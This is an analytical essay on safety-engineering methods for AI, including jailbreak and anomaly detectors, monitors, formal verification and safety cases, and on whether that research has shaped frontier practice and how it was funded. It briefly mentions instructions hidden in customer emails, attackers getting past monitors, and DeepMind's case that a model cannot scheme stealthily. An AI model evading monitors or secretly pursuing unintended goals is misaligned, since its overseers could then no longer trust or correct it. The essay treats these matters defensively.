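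AdaptiveGuard is a small guard model based on GPT-2. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one, and uses the smaller distance, so a prompt counts as unfamiliar only if it is far from both, whether or not it is harmful. In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5 percent of the jailbreaks, and 96.8 percent of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

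These results are much better than MOOD's, but the test was easier. AdaptiveGuard's training included 17,176 jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts. Its ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, while several of the attacks wrap a request in long instructions or code, so length alone may have been enough to detect many of them. Feng and colleagues checked MOOD for this problem and found that the lengths of its training and test conversations overlapped substantially.

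After an alarm, AdaptiveGuard uses the flagged prompt to update a small number of its parameters. It typically reached its best performance against a new type of attack after two updates, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed. But every prompt used in these updates was a real jailbreak. In use, some flagged prompts would be harmless, and training the guard model to block them would make it keep blocking similar prompts, so the shop would need a clerk to label the flagged emails before each update.

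A detector can also use the model's reply. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) scores the prompt and reply together, because a disguised request may look harmless until the model answers it. This improved on earlier OOD methods on three benchmarks, at best raising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.871 to 0.934. The approach suits failures such as flattery, where nothing in the prompt signals the problem, but it can detect them only after the model has replied.

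### Unusual activity inside the model

A model can give an ordinary answer for an unusual reason. The refund agent might approve a refund because the parcel is late or because of an instruction hidden in the email, with the same reply either way. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for differences in how the model produced an answer. It could catch failures that are not visible in the text, but it has to outperform simpler methods that treat activations as a list of numbers.

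Chen and colleagues looked for such differences in the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a layer's activations. They ran about 206,000 safe examples through each of six models and recorded the features active at the end of the model's reply. They then clustered the examples and kept only the most frequently active 1 to 2 percent of features. A new input's score is its distance from the nearest cluster centre, measured on those features alone. A second version learns which features to keep for each cluster and scores an input by how poorly those features reconstruct its activations.

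For each model, the table compares the AUC of the better version with two simple baselines. A Gaussian mixture works like Mahalanobis distance but treats the safe data as several clouds of points instead of one. The last column shows a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples.

| Model | Sparse features | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.982 |
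| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.983 |

The sparse features scored highest among the methods that used no unsafe examples on four of the six models, but usually by a small margin. Averaged over the five larger models, the two sparse-feature versions scored 0.904 and 0.909, the Gaussian mixture 0.903 and Mahalanobis distance 0.893. The trained probe beat them all on every model. Its advantage would probably shrink on kinds of harm missing from its training examples, which OOD detectors are meant to catch. Because the detector reads activations at the end of the reply, it may partly be detecting refusals, which would not help when the model complies with a harmful request.

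This detector also did worse on unfamiliar harmless inputs. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text, the AUC of the simpler version fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. Adjusting the scores for each cluster using 1 percent of the unsafe data and 1 percent of the new harmless data raised the AUC to between 0.96 and 0.99. After this adjustment, the version with learned features did slightly better than the trained probe on all six models. The best results came from combining a description of safe data with a few labelled examples, which gives up the original aim of needing no examples of harm.

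Shaheen and Mendelson studied how features follow one another through the layers of Gemma 2. Their aim was to keep an agent to its subject, so their reference set contained only requests within that subject. They kept the ten strongest features in each layer and counted how often feature i in one layer preceded feature j in the next. An input scores as unfamiliar if its transitions have a low average log probability:

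a = −average of log p(j | i)

In a preliminary test, checking which features were active gave an average AUC of 0.84. Checking pairs of features in adjacent layers raised it to 0.92, so the order of processing carries extra information.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared the full method with a likelihood ratio between the original model and a copy fine-tuned on the permitted subject. The hardest tests used permitted and forbidden requests from the same collection. On three of these collections, the two methods performed about equally well. On the fourth, which has 150 narrowly defined intents, the transition method did much worse with the smaller Gemma model. They think the features were too coarse to separate such similar requests. The shop would face the same difficulty if it wanted to separate refund requests from warranty claims.

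Neither experiment shows that information about a model's internal mechanism clearly beats simple statistics, though the transition method avoids fine-tuning a second copy of the model. Both experiments tested inputs that differ in content, such as harmful requests or other subjects. Neither tested the case that makes the idea attractive, in which the input and the answer both look normal and only the reason for the answer has changed.

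### Noticing that the inbox has changed

A detector that examines one email at a time can miss a change in the mix of emails. Suppose complaints about a kettle rise from 1 to 20 percent of the shop's emails after a product recall. Each complaint resembles ones already in the reference set. But if the agent handles kettle complaints badly, last month's limit on the failure rate no longer holds.

Statistical tests can compare the two months directly. Ganguly and colleagues describe one that Schilling published in 1986. It pools the emails from both months, finds the nearest neighbours of each email, and computes the share of neighbours that come from the same month as that email. If both months have the same number of emails and nothing has changed, that share should be about one half.

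Suppose each month has 30,000 emails, and kettle complaints are always closest to other kettle complaints. This month has 6,000 of the 6,300 complaints. About 91 percent of the complaints have a nearest neighbour from the same month, as do about 51 percent of the other emails, so the overall share is about 55 percent. Chance alone would move that share only a few tenths of a percentage point from 50 percent, so the shop would know that it has to test the agent again.

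The test is too slow to repeat for every new email, but the shop could easily run it once a month. It is poor at detecting small changes. If ten customers start using a new trick that makes the agent pay improper refunds, their emails move the overall share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A detector for single emails might flag them if the trick needs strange wording, but if the trick works in plain language, the shop has to rely on the limit its payment software enforces.

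## Judging whether this research has influenced frontier model safety

Resemblances between frontier safety methods and earlier work do not show that one field learned from the other. Frontier developers run monitors arranged like a simplex architecture, and researchers score prompts with distance measures first used on images. But shops asked managers to approve large refunds long before engineers described simplex, so a developer could add an approval step to an agent without having heard of runtime assurance.

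### Four tests of influence

Four kinds of evidence help to tell influence from resemblance:

1. Reuse: researchers apply the same equations or code to a language model. Anyone can check this by comparing the two.
2. Citation: researchers name the earlier work as their source. Some citations only lend authority, so it matters what the new work takes from the old.
3. Movement of people and money: the same researchers or funders appear in both fields. Ideas could have travelled with them, but this does not show which ones did.
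4. Adoption: a frontier developer uses the method on its own models. Without other evidence, the developer may have invented it independently.

OOD detection passes the reuse test most clearly. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 by extending Forte, their earlier image detector, to text. They kept Forte's neighbourhood measurements and computed them on text embeddings. Two of the T3 researchers also worked on LeanGuard, the proved gate for customer service agents, so researchers as well as methods have moved into this work. One T3 coauthor works at Google Research, but that is not evidence that Google uses the detector.

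Formal verification also passes the first three tests. Researchers have run CROWN on GPT-2, and Ladner, who co-wrote the last two reports on the verification competition, has used a verifier to study the same model. But GPT-2 is far from the frontier, so this work has influenced research but not yet what developers do.

Some papers explicitly cite runtime assurance research, for example *ADMITBench* and the work of Wan and colleagues, but it is harder to judge whether frontier developers have adopted it. The developers' monitors are laid out like runtime assurance systems, but we would expect that from anyone who wanted to check a model's output before using it.

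### What the Singapore Consensus adds

The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives a broad expert view of adoption. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acting as individuals. In the July report, Casper and Mindermann write that formal methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. They describe quantitative safety methods as neither common nor practical for these systems, though further work may change that.

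The Consensus's verdict is about the models' behaviour and does not rule out other uses of formal verification near a frontier model. The same passage mentions proofs about AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain it. LeanGuard shows that such proofs can already work on a small scale.

By contrast, Casper and Mindermann call monitoring "nearly ubiquitous" among frontier systems, with varying rigour. They warn that attackers can get past monitors and that training a model against its monitor can make the monitor less reliable. They liken these techniques to practice in cybersecurity and content moderation. This resemblance does not settle where the monitors came from, but it suggests that they are more closely related to tools in those fields than to simplex. A spam filter also classifies text and blocks some of it, and nobody proves that it will act in time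 for a fallback to work.

The term "runtime assurance", at least, is now used in work on frontier AI safety. A companion report on agents, which draws on input from frontier developers, lists it among ten principles for managing agents' risks. But a shared term alone is the weakest degree of transfer.

### How safety cases reached frontier AI

The safety case is a clearer example of borrowing from safety engineering. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it can combine evidence from all three techniques. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them after accidents cast doubt on the older practice of following fixed design rules.

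Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed them for advanced AI. Their framework follows failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. It offers four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the AI system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: it could not do so given the measures around it.
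- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example safety arguments. They rated formal certification "strong" for the confidence it could provide and how well it would scale to more powerful systems, but "weak" for practicality. They knew of no formal property that would make a complete argument for trustworthiness. Monitoring was among the three arguments they rated highest overall.

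*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) then set out what such a document should contain. Both papers justify the idea by its use in other industries, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Research on frontier AI safety cases also draws on earlier engineering work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) cites work on nuclear power, air traffic services and autonomous systems. Its acknowledgements include Robin Bloomfield, who helped to develop Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies that method to frontier models.

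Feakins and colleagues nevertheless argue that frontier safety cases omit most of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case early in development, record how each decision reduces a hazard, and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Frontier safety cases mostly rely on whether a finished model showed dangerous behaviour in tests. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft engine safe because test planes have not crashed. They also point out that Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing safety cases alongside "risk cases", which the UK Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected.

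They conclude that past success in nuclear power or aviation supports frontier safety cases only if developers also adopt the techniques behind that success. This is a fair test, and current practice only partly meets it. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on deployment decisions, though Buhl and colleagues mention safety cases that begin before development. Frontier developers cannot trace most of a model's behaviour to design decisions, but they can still record some decisions that matter, such as removing text about weapons from the training data.

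Engineers themselves are also extending the fuller method to frontier models. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" approach. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports their centre at the University of York, says the approach builds on three of the centre's earlier frameworks, including one for machine learning in autonomous systems, and also covers frontier models.

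It is less certain that safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they do, though most practitioners consider them effective. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* finds experts divided. Writing a safety case forces developers to state their assumptions, but setting out to argue that a system is safe may encourage them to overlook evidence that it is not.

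### A fragment for the refund agent

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Part of the shop's case might look like this:

- Scope: one version of the agent answers customers' emails for a month. Without a clerk's approval, the gate pays at most one refund per email and at most 50 euros per refund.
- Objective: the expected cost of improper automatic refunds is below 2,000 euros for the month.
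- Argument: the cost cannot exceed the number of improper refunds times the largest permitted refund, so limiting both limits the cost.

The evidence then supports four claims:

| Claim | Technique | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate never pays more than its limits allow | Formal verification | A machine-checked proof | A change to the gate's code |
| The agent has no other way to pay, and larger refunds wait for a clerk | Runtime assurance | A review of the agent's access and tests of the hold | A new payment tool |
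| At most 0.1 percent of emails lead to an improper refund | Random sampling | 3,000 test emails in which clerks found no improper refund | A new model or a change in the emails |
| This month's emails resemble the test emails | OOD detection | A statistical comparison of the two sets | A new kind of email too rare to affect the comparison |

If the shop gets 30,000 emails a month, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means 30 improper refunds. At 50 euros each, they cost 1,500 euros, which meets the objective at the sampling result's 95 percent confidence level. If the gate allowed refunds of 900 euros, the same failure rate could cost 27,000 euros. The proof limits the size of each loss, the sample gives an upper bound on how often losses occur, and OOD detection can warn the shop when it needs a new sample.

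The main weakness is that the sampled failure rate does not cover an adversarial customer who finds a wording that always works. The shop could set the gate to cap automatic refunds per customer and add that cap to the proof. A further claim about misleading replies would have to rely on a guard model's measured recall rather than a proof.

Feakins and colleagues would also want to see the decisions made before the tests. The shop should record why it gave the agent no direct access to the bank, which hazards this removed, and who will withdraw the case if the emails change.

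### A published frontier safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its frontier model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that the model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a highly skilled human to do this. It then uses tests on substitute tasks to argue that the model does not have both.

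The case therefore uses none of the three techniques for its main evidence, which comes from capability tests that support an inability argument.

Safety engineering did shape the review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), which applied Assurance 2.0 and included Bloomfield among its six reviewers. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the case for its unusually explicit argument but found that it did not define "severe harm" or specify whether the system included tools and safeguards. Google DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis with the case. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

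They also questioned the claim about stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, without any concealment. An enforced limit on total orders might have contained that failure. This suggests that evidence from runtime assurance would strengthen a case like Google DeepMind's, because it would also cover harm from ordinary mistakes.

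Anthropic's Risk Reports are similar. The first one under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy assesses catastrophic risk based on both what the company's models can do and the measures that limit the risk. Such an assessment can use evidence about monitors, which an argument based only on the models' inability to cause catastrophe would not need.

### Who paid for the earlier research

The US defence research agency DARPA was an early funder of all three techniques. In August 2017 it announced its Assured Autonomy programme, which aimed to make learning systems such as driverless vehicles and drones more predictable (DARPA, 2017). DARPA called the goal "continual assurance", meaning that engineers would gather evidence during design, then keep monitoring and updating that evidence as the system and its surroundings changed. DARPA gave priority to military vehicles and planned to release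 the tools publicly.

A participant's page, *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, describes Vanderbilt University's work on OOD detection and testing for rare failures, part of a programme that also covered formal verification. DARPA's own description gives no budget. It does not mention language models either, which is unsurprising because the programme began two years before GPT-2. A later DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. This programme is also about trust in autonomous systems, according to CSIAC, a US defence information centre.

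The US National Science Foundation (NSF) came closer to frontier AI with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which offered $20 million over two years, capped at $1.5 million per project. Applicants had to state a precise safety property for a whole system and provide rigorous evidence for it, through mathematical proof or experiments. The programme also sought better ways to detect unfamiliar conditions during operation. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, the main threat to frontier developers' content monitors.

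NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. One, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, concerns OOD detection. Another, in Illinois and South Carolina, is developing a "Data-enabled Simplex" for autonomous systems. Two projects deal with generative AI:

- At Harvard, researchers planned mathematical guarantees, checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT.
- At UCLA and the University of Illinois, researchers planned ways to verify and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences.

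The announcement describes what the researchers intended to do, so it is evidence of NSF's priorities and not of results on language models.

T3, the clearest example of reuse, had NSF funding. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge awards 2117439 and 2112606. NSF award numbers begin with the fiscal year, so both date from 2021, before the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme existed. NSF therefore helped pay to adapt an OOD method from images to text, but through other programmes.

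DARPA and NSF, which have funded assurance of vehicles and robots, may also fund work much closer to frontier models. The grants website Granted AI reports that they plan a joint forum called AI Forge to fund and manage university research on topics including interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a partner.

### Frontier models as assurance tools

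Foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, are also influencing assurance research. Zheng and colleagues want to use them to help assure vehicles, drones and robots. A model could extract requirements from written documents, propose test scenarios, or turn camera images into an explicit map of objects and their positions. Engineers could then use the map to state rules in terms of objects such as pedestrians, rather than pixels.

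A separate tool would check each specification for contradictions and compare it with how the system behaves, because the model's answers would not be trusted. A perception component that reports a pedestrian would also have to report its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is reliable.

The plan is still a research agenda, but AI already helps with related work, as the AI-built verifier Vibecheck and the certificates in *LLM2Cert* show. This help improves the safety of physical systems and could also lead to better verifiers for language models, but it does not by itself make the frontier models that provide it safer.

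### Should these grants count as AI safety research?

Anyone totalling spending on AI safety has to decide whether to include programmes like these. One could argue for including them in full because their methods and people carry over to frontier AI safety, often in ways nobody could predict when the money was awarded. Forte, for example, was for images before Ganguly and colleagues used it to detect harmful prompts. At least one funder, Open Philanthropy, has taken this view. It recommended $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

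Most of the outputs concern systems other than frontier models, which is the case for counting them only in part. For example, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, describes a gate that blends commands from two controllers so that robots lose less performance when it intervenes. The idea of checking a backup plan before acting may help developers of AI agents, but someone still has to work out what a safe backup plan is for sending an email.

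For the 11 NSF projects, the two approaches give very different totals:

| Count | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | All 11 projects | $10.9 million |
| Narrow | The two projects on generative AI | At most $3 million, given the limit per project |

The Wisconsin project is a borderline case because its description does not specify a kind of system. The broad approach would also include Assured Autonomy, but the narrow one would not. Under either approach, a search limited to programmes with "safe" or "assured" in their names would miss the awards behind T3.

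The narrow count better measures the money that goes directly to making frontier models safe. The broad count is more useful to a funder who wants to include the wider field, from which new methods may come. A third approach is to count a grant once researchers have applied its results to language models. This would include T3's funding, but it can only be done years later and would miss work whose value has yet to appear. Under any of these approaches, adding Open Philanthropy's $5 million to NSF's total would count it twice, because NSF passes that money on through the same grants.
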